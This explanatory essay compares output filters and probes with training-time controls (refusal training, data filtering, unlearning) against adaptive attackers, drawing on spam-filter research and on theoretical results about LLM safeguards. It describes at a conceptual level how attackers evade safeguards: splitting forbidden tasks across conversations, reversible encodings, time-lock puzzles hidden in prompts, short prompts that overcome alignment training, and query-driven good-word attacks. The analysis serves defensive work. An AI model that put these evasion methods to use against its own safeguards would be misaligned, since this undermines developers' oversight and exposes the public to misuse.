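# Output filters versus training-time controls against adaptive attackers: evidence from spam filtering and AI safeguards

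## Filtering a model's answers versus training the model

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. The knowledge that makes it useful to a microbiologist or a network engineer also makes it useful to someone who wants to grow a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers. Developers have two broad ways to withhold help with such harm. They can use a *training-time control*, which changes the model itself, through its data or its training, so that it cannot or will not give the help. Or they can leave the model unchanged and run a *classifier*, a separate program that scores the traffic between user and model and blocks an exchange when the score passes a threshold. A classifier that scores the model's output is an *output classifier*, or output filter.

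The large developers use both output filters and training-time controls. It is harder to say how much each contributes, because attackers look for a new trick when one stops working.

### A request on its way through the safeguards

Suppose a user asks a model to write working attack code for a flaw in a hospital's remote-login software.

A classifier scores the request as it comes in. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described an early system of this kind at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with one classifier for requests and another for answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage check on that model. A fast classifier decides only whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. It passes the ones that do to a slower model, which judges how dangerous a particular answer is. The fast classifier blocks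 nothing by itself, which makes sense because a question from the hospital's own IT staff would count as cybersecurity, just as the hospital request would.

If the request gets through, the model's response depends on its training. *Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests, so it will probably refuse. A user who expects a refusal will use a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but roughly one in twelve still got past its refusal training.

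An output classifier sees only the model's answer, so it can miss a harmful answer written in code words that look harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer together with the request. It scores the answer in small batches as the model produces it, so it can stop a reply partway through. OpenAI adds *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. When a probe flags a reply, the system pauses it, runs a separate check, and then either blocks the rest or lets it continue.

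A blocked exchange can end in a plain refusal or in a *fallback*, where the system sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic chose fallback for Claude Fable 5, saying in its launch announcement of June 9, 2026, that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer the blocked requests and that users would see a notice each time. According to Anthropic's developer guide, blocks and trained refusals both come back labeled "refusal", so software calling the model has to check a second field, which names the classifier that fired, to tell them apart. Beyond blocking individual exchanges, OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and suspends or bans some of them.

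### What each control changes

A filter doesn't change the model's abilities or dispositions. At the Fable 5 launch, for example, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which is for a small group of vetted organisations, is Fable 5 with some of the classifiers lifted. Anthropic said the two perform effectively the same in sessions where no classifier fires. The classifiers did not change the model's knowledge of attack code or how readily it would write some. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model.

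This makes a filter easy to replace, loosen or remove for one customer. It also means the filter protects only traffic that passes through it. With an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, the user can run the model without the filter.

Training-time controls go into the model and travel with it. The main ones are:

- **Filtering pretraining data:** removing text on a dangerous subject before the model learns from it.
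- **Refusal training:** training the model to decline harmful requests.
- **Adversarial training:** finding attacks that work on the current version and training on them, so that the next version resists them.
- **Unlearning:** altering a finished model so that it loses something it has already learned.

Training-time controls differ in how deeply they change a model. Refusal training and adversarial training mostly change how a model behaves, and the knowledge tends to stay. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that further training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered biology text out of the pretraining data, so that the model never acquired the knowledge. However, their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it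 in the prompt or through a search tool.

Unlearning aims to produce the same ignorance after training, but it is often unclear whether a given method does so. The position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) requires the altered model to be approximately equivalent to one retrained without the data in question. Any useful skill the model got from that data must therefore be lost too. A method that keeps the skill may be valuable, but under this definition it is suppression rather than unlearning. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal.

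Some safeguards combine features of filters and training. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky, which gives a trained behaviour some of a filter's flexibility. Probes are outside the model, like filters, but depend on its activations, so OpenAI has to train a new set for each model.

### Thresholds and rare harms

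A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score is too high. This choice is difficult because harmful requests are rare.

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. (The 0.05% is realistic, because Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged that share of queries in a month of real traffic.) The classifier then flags 95 harmful exchanges and misses 5 (*false negatives*). It also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges (*false positives*). Of the 5,095 flags, 95 are correct, or 1.9%.

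The share of flags that are right is the classifier's *precision*. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting phishing websites, gives the general formula:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R \cdot r}{R \cdot r + F \cdot (1 - r)}$$

Here $R$ is the share of harmful cases caught, $F$ the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, and $r$ the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful. In the example $r$ is 0.00001, so the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless exchange in 105,000, about a fiftieth of its current rate.

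*SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial text-safety service, points out that precision on a test set where half the examples are harmful is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a human moderator will face. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how precision falls as attacks become rarer, using detectors meant to spot AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector ranked attacks above harmless cases about 88% of the time, but when 2% of cases were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% were attacks, its precision fell to 0.4%. At the 2% rate, precision was 11.7% against ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% against harmless cases chosen to be difficult.

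A classifier with low precision can still be useful if its false flags do little harm. In the hypothetical service, the 5,000 false flags fall on one harmless exchange in 2,000, and if the penalty is an answer from a slightly weaker model, most users will never notice. If every flag instead went to a human reviewer or closed an account, the classifier would cause about 53 wasted reviews or wrongful account closures for each real case.

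Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example, and all three rows are invented.

| Score needed to block | Harmful caught | Harmless wrongly flagged | Harmful missed per day | False flags per day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.005% | 30 | 500 | 12% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.05% | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

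Going from the middle row to the bottom one stops four more harmful exchanges a day but blocks 45,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the four would have led to. Email providers have generally judged that it is not, and their filters remove a message only when it is almost certainly spam. Anthropic made the opposite choice with Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

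A better classifier can partly escape the trade-off. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked nearly all biology questions. Two months later, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic had moved the boundary, but it had also made the classifier better at telling a question about lab results from one about virology research.

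### Evasion and poisoning

The 95% in the example is an average over the harmful requests that happened to arrive. An attacker who rewords a request until it falls in the other 5% can then send that version repeatedly. Changing an input so that a fixed filter or model fails to treat it as harmful is called *evasion*. Spammers were doing this two decades ago. In *Communications of the ACM* in 2007, the spam-filter researchers Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman recalled how quickly senders learned which words to avoid and which innocent ones to add. Jailbreaks are also evasion, whether they get past a classifier or a trained refusal.

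*Poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker puts chosen examples into the training data so that the resulting filter or model makes the mistakes the attacker wants. Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good and retrained its filters on the answers. A spammer who got enough accounts into that pool could have corrupted the training data by labeling his own mail as good.

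Classifiers and language models both learn from data, so both are open to poisoning as well as evasion. The risk of poisoning depends on where the data comes from. Anthropic trains its classifiers largely on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and what is not, which leaves outsiders little to tamper with. Pretraining data is more exposed. O'Brien and colleagues note that modern collections hold at least hundreds of millions of documents, far more than anyone could read. Defending against evasion can also make poisoning easier, because the natural defense is to retrain quickly on fresh examples from users, and relying more on those examples gives attackers more opportunity to poison the data.

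### Counting the costs on both sides

Neither company promises an unbreakable system. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI thinks every deep-learning model probably has some *universal jailbreaks*, single jailbreaks that work on most or all harmful questions in a domain, and it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. The resources that attackers and defenders need, and the time it takes to adapt, are therefore more informative for comparing filters with training than whether either has been broken.

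*Attacker cost* covers the hours, queries, money and skill that a successful attack takes, as well as any loss in the quality of the model's answers. A jailbreak that gets past the filter can also make the model much less capable, so the attacker gains less from it. When Cunningham and colleagues ran a set of hard science questions through two jailbreaks that disguise requests and answers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other.

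*Defender cost* consists of computing power, false positives and lost capability. Filters used to need substantial extra computing power. In a January 2026 summary of its classifier work, Anthropic reported that its first generation added 23.7% to compute and its second added roughly 1%. Most of the saving came from checking in two stages. A probe screens every exchange with almost no extra compute, because it reads activations the model has already computed, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a full classifier. In the trial on real traffic, 5.5% of exchanges went on to the second stage. At the invented service that would be 550,000 a day, of which the second stage would block about 5,000. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, found that probes trained on short inputs did not generalize to long ones.

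Training-time controls have similar drawbacks. The data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, so the larger worry there is lost capability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, still calls the method a blunt instrument because it removes knowledge related to a danger along with the dangerous knowledge itself. Refusal training, like a classifier, produces false positives. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI's score for safe handling of the most severe biology prompts rose from 0.943 to 0.998, while the score for not refusing harmless ones fell from 0.989 to 0.978. A trained model also has a threshold, in effect, but it is spread through the weights, and nobody can read it or adjust it directly.

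*Time to adapt* includes both how long attackers need to get around a new defence and how long the defender needs to respond. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman could train a new spam filter from scratch in about an hour, and saw spammers adapt to some new techniques within a week. In June 2026 Anthropic trained and tested a new classifier against one reported bypass in under three weeks, but it produced more false positives on routine coding. Pretraining filters are the slowest to revise. O'Brien and colleagues needed only a day and a half to filter their data, but fixing a hole found later requires training the model again.

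### Why spam is the obvious comparison

Spam filters have a much longer record than the classifiers that guard language models, which have been used at scale for only a few years. Microsoft researchers began building spam filters that learn from examples in 1997, when spam was a minor share of email. By 2007, according to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, it was as much as 80%. Since the early 2000s, these filters have faced spammers who make money by getting through. The spammers open accounts with the big email services to test their messages, and they change their methods when delivery drops. Spam differs from AI misuse in important ways, including that one missed message usually does little harm, but no other kind of text classifier has faced adaptive attackers with a financial motive for so long.

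## What theory says about filters and about trained behaviour

Spam was also the test case for an early general theory of classifiers under attack. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier labels each message as spam or legitimate. Adversary can rewrite his own spam before sending it but cannot change anyone else's mail.

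### The game between spammer and filter

In the spam game, Classifier gains 1 for every correct label and loses 1 for every spam message it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the version of the game. Adversary gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and nothing for one that Classifier blocks. Disguising a message reduces Adversary's payoff by $W(x, x')$, where $x$ is the message he would like to send and $x'$ is the one he sends instead. $W$ is the sum of the reductions for each change. It can represent work, or sales lost because the reworded pitch is less persuasive.

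The filter is *naive Bayes*, the usual method for spam at the time, which treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. It adds the evidence up as *log-odds*, the logarithm of how many times likelier the message is to be spam than legitimate:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

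With a penalty of 100, blocking a spam message instead of passing it improves Classifier's payoff by 2 (from −1 to 1), while blocking a legitimate one worsens it by 101 (from 1 to −100). Blocking therefore improves the expected payoff only when the odds of spam are above a threshold of 50.5 to 1. The *gap* of a message is its log-odds of being spam minus the logarithm of that threshold.

To get a blocked message through, the spammer has to close the gap. He looks for the cheapest set of changes that does so, and makes them only if

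$$W(x, x') < \Delta U_A$$

where $\Delta U_A$ is what getting the message through is worth to him. In the worst case, finding the cheapest set exactly is a computationally hard problem, but Dalvi and colleagues gave a method that approximates it as closely as the spammer likes, so the difficulty protects nobody.

Suppose a message has a gap of 2.0, success is worth 4 to the spammer, and he can choose from three changes. Change A costs 1 and lowers the log-odds by 0.9, B costs 1 and lowers them by 1.2, and C costs 3 and lowers them by 2.5. A and B together close the gap, lowering the log-odds by 2.1 at a cost of 2. C alone would also close it, but costs 3. The spammer therefore uses A and B to evade the filter, since their combined cost is less than the value of success.

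Now the defender widens the gap to 3.2. A and B together no longer close it, and neither does C alone. The spammer needs C plus one of the others, which costs 4. That is at least as much as success is worth to him, so he stops.

| Gap | Cheapest disguise | Cost | Does he evade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 | B | 1 | Yes |
| Above 1.2, up to 2.1 | A and B | 2 | Yes |
| Above 2.1, up to 2.5 | C | 3 | Yes |
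| Above 2.5, up to 3.7 | B and C | 4 | No |
| Above 3.7, up to 4.6 | A, B and C | 5 | No |

The cost rises in steps, so any gap above 2.5 would have deterred this spammer as well as 3.2 did. A defender who knew the spammer's options could have stopped him by widening the gap less than half as much.

### What a wider gap costs

The simplest way to widen the gap by 1.2 is to lower the log threshold by 1.2, which affects everyone's mail. This change divides the odds of spam needed for blocking by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. With the penalty of 100, the minimum odds for blocking fall from 50.5 to 1 to about 15 to 1. If the filter's probabilities are accurate, about 2% of the newly blocked messages with odds near 50.5 to 1 are legitimate, as are about 6% of those near 15 to 1.

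The number of false positives depends on how much legitimate mail scores in the band. Suppose one legitimate message in 1,000 does, at a service that handles 100,000 legitimate messages a day. The filter then blocks another 100 a day, a loss of 10,100 on Classifier's scale. Stopping an additional spam message gains 2, so the change has to stop more than 5,050 a day to be worthwhile. Stopping undisguised spam in the band cannot make up the loss, because the old threshold was already the best one for undisguised mail, so the gain has to come from stopping disguised messages.

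Dalvi and colleagues proposed a more selective response. For each incoming message $x'$, their adversary-aware filter works out which spam messages would have had $x'$ as their cheapest worthwhile disguise. It adds up the probabilities of those originals, and of $x'$ itself if a spammer would have sent it unchanged:

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

Here $A(x)$ is the message the spammer sends when he starts from $x$. The spam score rises only for messages that a spammer would have reason to produce, and in the experiments this recovered most of the accuracy lost to the disguises.

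It works only if the spammer behaves as predicted. In the model, spammers always disguise spam that is easy to disguise. The formula therefore assigns zero probability of being spam to such a message if it arrives undisguised, and the filter would let it through. The game also assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs, that the spammer knows the filter's exact probabilities, and that nobody has poisoned the training data.

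The classifier in the game does not have to be a separate program. A trained refusal also sets a boundary that takes an attacker effort to cross, though the developer cannot simply shift it by 1.2.

### Learning about a filter by testing it

A real spammer does not know the filter's probabilities. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how well he could evade the filter using only test messages. He starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and an ideal sales pitch. He then sends test messages to his own account, one after another, and sees whether the filter blocks each one. He is looking for a message that passes and is nearly as close to his ideal as any passing message can be, which he can find without reconstructing the filter.

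Lowd and Meek wanted to know whether the number of queries needed for evasion is *polynomial*, growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, or exponential. For a filter with 1,000 yes-or-no features, the square of 1,000 is a million, while $2^{1000}$ has 302 digits. A provider could rely on keeping its filter secret, as people rely on a long password, if evasion took exponentially many queries, but secrecy only delays the attacker if it takes polynomially many.

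For *linear* filters, such as naive Bayes, which give each feature a weight and add the weights up, the number of queries an attacker needs is polynomial in most cases. When features can take any numerical value, he changes the blocked message into the passing one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. This identifies a feature that matters, using at most one query per feature. He then finds the exact point where the verdict flips, measures the other features against it, and changes the feature that has the most effect for its cost. Lowd and Meek proved that he can get as close to the minimum cost as he likes.

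Features that are either present or absent, like words, are harder for the attacker. Even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the attacker doesn't need to know this. He can start from a message that passes and move it towards his ideal message, undoing a change or replacing two changes with one whenever the result still passes. If every change counts equally, he ends up with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

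Some filters can resist adaptive attackers. If a filter passes only two messages and the attacker knows one, he can find the other only by luck or by trying every possible message, but such a filter would be useless for email.

These theorems apply only to a filter that doesn't change. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still help him after it is retrained. The theorems also don't cover a language model used as a classifier, because it is not linear. The assumption that an attacker can query the filter applies more easily to AI safeguards, since a user who sees a refusal or fallback notice gets a yes-or-no answer.

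### When the defender moves first

If attackers can probe a filter, its designer should assume they will learn it. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) built this assumption into their model in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. The defender commits to a filter, and the attacker sees it before responding. Economists call a game with this order of moves a *Stackelberg game*.

One alternative is *minimax* design, which prepares for an attacker who wants to do the defender as much damage as possible. Brückner and Scheffer considered this too pessimistic for many uses, because a fraudster wants profit, and his profit is not simply the provider's loss. Another is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which both sides choose at once and neither can gain by changing its choice alone. The defender can rely on playing the equilibrium if there is only one, the attacker plays it too, and he has no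 information about the filter when he chooses. An attacker with a single test account can learn about the filter, which breaks the last condition. The Stackelberg solution does not require these conditions, but it assumes that the attacker acts rationally and that the defender has estimated his costs well.

The defender chooses the filter settings $w$ that leave him best off after the attacker's reply:

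$$w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\ \max_{D \in \mathcal{D}(w)} L(w, D)$$

$L$ is the defender's loss, $D$ is the mail after the attacker has altered it, and $\mathcal{D}(w)$ is the set of the attacker's best replies to $w$. The defender takes the maximum because several replies may suit the attacker equally well, and the defender prepares for the one that causes the greatest loss.

Such problems are hard to solve in general, but Brückner and Scheffer found manageable cases. In one, the sender wants every message to score as low as possible. The best filter then keeps a margin of $1+\kappa$ on the spam side of its boundary and only $1-\kappa$ on the legitimate side. $\kappa$ grows as messages become easier to alter and falls to zero when altering them is prohibitively difficult. This resembles the wider gap in the worked example, but here it follows from the order of moves. The safety margin around Fable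 5 can be defended in the same way, since attackers will push harmful requests towards whatever boundary they find.

The game ends after the attacker's first reply, so it leaves out the defender's next move. That omission matters more for a classifier, which its developer can replace quickly, than for a pretraining filter.

### Attacks that a filter cannot see

In all of these games, the defender judges one message at a time. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that splits a forbidden output into harmless parts, which the attacker requests in separate conversations and then combines. The paper's example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until he pays. Its individual functions can be harmless. A filter can judge every conversation correctly and still fail to stop the attack, because none of them contains anything it should block.

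The attacker has to know how to divide the task and reassemble it, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge can make the attack worthless. For instance, any forbidden text can be divided into letters, but only someone who already has the text knows which letters to ask for. The researchers recommend judging the risk case by case.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved a stricter result about filters that see only the output. Suppose the model will apply any reversible encoding that a user describes, and the user can decode the result. Any innocent-looking output might then be an encoded harmful one, so a filter that must never pass harmful content has to block everything. Early models followed such instructions unreliably, but Glukhov and colleagues expected tools such as code interpreters to fix that. The proof doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the request, as an exchange classifier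 does, or to a probe that reads the model's activations, although splitting a task across conversations can still defeat both.

A later paper measured what an attacker gains this way. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compared the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before he consults the model, $p$, with his confidence afterwards, $q$:

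$$\text{leakage} = q \log\frac{q}{p}$$

Going from 10% to 90% confidence counts as a leakage of 1.98, while going from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.02. The attacker's confidence rises ninefold in both cases, but at 0.9% he still knows almost nothing. To limit leakage, the paper proposes a defence that randomly returns empty answers, more often when a question could reveal more. Honest users lose those answers too. The paper proves that any defence that caps leakage must give up some usefulness, because the same facts serve good and bad purposes. Refusal training has the same problem, since a model that answers harmless questions leaks just as much without a filter as with one.

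A filter is also vulnerable because it has to use much less compute than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models this difference is enough to defeat any filter on incoming requests.

The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a message locked so that opening it takes a set amount of computation, which extra computers cannot speed up. In the standard version, the solver must square a number many times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut, so locking is quick. In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle and then carries out the request. A filter with much less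 time than the model cannot open the puzzle or tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

The result depends on secure time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers assume but have not proved to exist. It also needs a model that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions inside them. Ball and colleagues built such a model for the proof. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, and they did not show that any deployed model behaves this way. The model they built also answers in plain text after solving the puzzle, so an output classifier could still catch the answer.

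Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It covers cases where the harm is hidden in the answer and neither the model nor the filter can check which answers are harmful. That description could fit their example of a complex business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain kinds of clients. It fits working attack code much less well, because an expert can often recognise the danger by reading the code. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

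They conclude that developers cannot guarantee safety with filters that have no access to the model's internals. Probes have that access, so the theorems do not establish how much probes can add.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Refusal training does use the model's internals, but it tends to make bad behaviour rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed why that may not be enough. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources:

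$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}$$

$P_{-}$ is an ill-behaved source of text, $P_{+}$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved source before anyone has typed a prompt. Training makes $\alpha$ small. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues the text in front of it. Each sentence that is more typical of $P_{-}$ shifts weight towards $P_{-}$, and after enough of them the whole model behaves like $P_{-}$. The number of sentences needed is at most about

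$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the least evidence that a sentence gives on average, and $\epsilon$ is how far the model's behaviour may still be from that of the ill-behaved source.

Because the length of the attack depends on the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, making the ill-behaved source much rarer lengthens the attack only slightly. From experiments with Meta's Llama models on traits such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, five sentences are enough if the ill-behaved source starts with a weight of one in 66 million ($\log(1/\alpha) = 18$). If training makes it 160,000 times rarer ($\log(1/\alpha) = 30$), the attacker needs seven.

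Training might even make the prompt shorter. In the Llama experiments, $\beta$ was about five times as large after alignment training as before it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training makes the bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct. If $\beta$ rose to 20 in the example, two sentences would be enough, even at the lower $\alpha$.

A fixed opening instruction to behave well means the attacker needs a longer prompt, with the added length roughly proportional to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the model's early refusals become part of the text it continues, so the attacker has to write more to overcome them. Generating many answers and keeping the best-behaved one helps little. With 1,000 answers and $\beta = 5$, the attacker needs only one or two more sentences.

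The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is above zero, that the ill-behaved source stays ill-behaved whatever the prompt, and that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the text gets. Nobody can separate a real model into two such sources, so Wolf and colleagues used models fine-tuned to behave badly as stand-ins. The theorem also covers only a model's willingness to behave badly, not its competence. A model that has never learned how to grow a pathogen will not learn it from a prompt full of bad behaviour, which is the argument for filtering the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

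The prompt in the proof would also be easy for a filter to detect. It consists of text typical of the ill-behaved source, and the proof works because such text is easy to tell from well-behaved text. A higher $\beta$ makes the prompt shorter but makes each sentence more conspicuous to a classifier that reads the input. A filter might therefore stop this attack where training cannot, although an attacker could look for a less obvious prompt.

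That does not make detection easy in general. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, studied inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, such as images with a few changed pixels. A robust classifier must label the altered image correctly, while a detector may reject it. Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector that withstands alterations up to size $\epsilon$ can build a classifier that withstands alterations up to $\epsilon/2$.

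When the detector rejects an image, this classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ for one that the detector accepts, and copies its label. The unaltered original is within that distance, so the search always succeeds. The image it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, where the detector makes no mistakes, so the copied label is correct. The search is far too slow for practical use, but it needs no more training data than the detector did, and a shortage of data seems to be what limits robust classifiers. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

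The proof covers small alterations that leave the correct label unchanged. A jailbreak can rewrite an entire request, so the result applies to language models only by analogy. Still, it is a reason to be suspicious when a detector that needs little compute appears to solve a problem that training has not solved.

### Why the theorems do not give a price

Impossibility results for filters can be narrower than they sound. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any text, a perfect output filter exists only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can always tell whether an output breaks the rule. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is not, and every filter for it makes infinitely many mistakes.

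A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong on only a tiny share of real traffic. For any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones at a lower rate than that. Real models also have a maximum output length, so they have finitely many possible outputs and a perfect filter exists in principle. The theorem doesn't show how to find that filter or what resources it would take to run. Perfect control is easier when the rule concerns an AI agent's actions. A monitor can enforce such a rule exactly if the developer can list the forbidden actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop it.

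A low average error rate is not enough when attackers choose the inputs. Amer and colleagues point out that the expected loss per use is at least the product of the share of uses that come from attackers, their chance of getting a forbidden output, and the loss from each such output. At the invented service with 10 million exchanges a day, 5 of the 100 harmful ones got through. If the attackers find a wording that always works, all 100 get through. The harm is then 20 times as great, but the filter's overall error rate rises only from 0.05005% to 0.051%.

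None of these results shows how much effort an attacker needs to find that wording. Wolf and colleagues count the sentences in a finished prompt, but not the attempts it takes to write one that works on a commercial model. Ball and colleagues' attacker needs little computing power, but also needs a model that complies. For someone splitting up a task, the main difficulty may be having the expertise to reassemble it. Lowd and Meek do count queries, but their bound is the same whether a provider lets a stranger open 1,000 test accounts an hour or closes an account after three blocked messages.

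## Experiments on evading and retraining spam filters

Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can evade a linear filter with a polynomial number of queries, which could still mean thousands or billions. In 2005 they also attacked filters trained on real mail and counted the queries they needed.

These experiments exploit the fact that a naive Bayes filter scores a message by adding up the log-odds of its individual words. A word four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds about 1.4 to the score, and a word four times as common in legitimate mail subtracts the same amount. A spammer can therefore keep "mortgage" in his pitch and add enough words typical of legitimate mail to outweigh it, which researchers call a *good word attack*.

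### Good words with and without feedback

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) tested such attacks on two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Both add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The filters learned from 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labeled before May 2004. The test set was 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. Lowd and Meek set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail, though some of that 10% came from volunteers' labeling mistakes.

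A spammer without feedback has to guess which words the filter associates with legitimate mail. Random dictionary words backfired, probably because spammers were already padding their mail with them. Common English words worked, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. The best guesses were words that appeared often in ordinary English text and rarely in a public archive of spam. It took only 112 of these to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 149 to do the same against the maximum entropy filter.

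These two figures make the attack look easier than it is, because each is the best result from four collections of English text. The 112 words came from Reuters news articles, but a spammer using a list from the same articles needed 735 words against the maximum entropy filter. Without feedback, the spammer would not know which list to use.

A spammer with a test account can find out which words help spam pass the filter. He first finds a message that the filter only just blocks, using the same word-by-word search as in the query theory. He then adds dictionary words to it one at a time, and any word that gets it through is a good word. With more test messages, he can also identify the strongest good words. The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through.

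| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Test messages | Maximum entropy: words | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Most of the value of feedback came early. Against naive Bayes, the first 3,083 test messages saved the spammer 53 words, or about 58 messages per word. The next 59,000 saved only 30 more, or nearly 2,000 messages per word. Whether so many test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

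The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but a spammer with feedback needed only about a third as many good words to defeat it. Its weights were more extreme, and its single best word took a typical blocked message 63% of the way to passing, compared with 13% for the best word in naive Bayes. Retraining it with smaller weights forced the attacker to add 60% to 100% more words. It was still easier to fool than naive Bayes, and shrinking the weights further would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail.

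### The cheapest disguise for one message

A spammer can reuse a good word list, but in the experiment that accompanied their query theory, Lowd and Meek measured how few words he had to add or obscure to disguise one particular message. They used the same Hotmail training data and the same two kinds of filter, with 1,000 runs for each filter and each of three word lists.

The attack's median disguise needed between 10.5% and 16.7% more changes than the minimum possible. The worst needed 50% more, and the theoretical limit was 100%. When the spammer could choose from 23,000 dictionary words, the median attack took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against the maximum entropy filter. With lists of only 1,000 words, the medians fell by about nine-tenths, to between 9,000 and 25,000, but the disguises needed somewhat more changes (31 or 34 against naive Bayes instead of 23).

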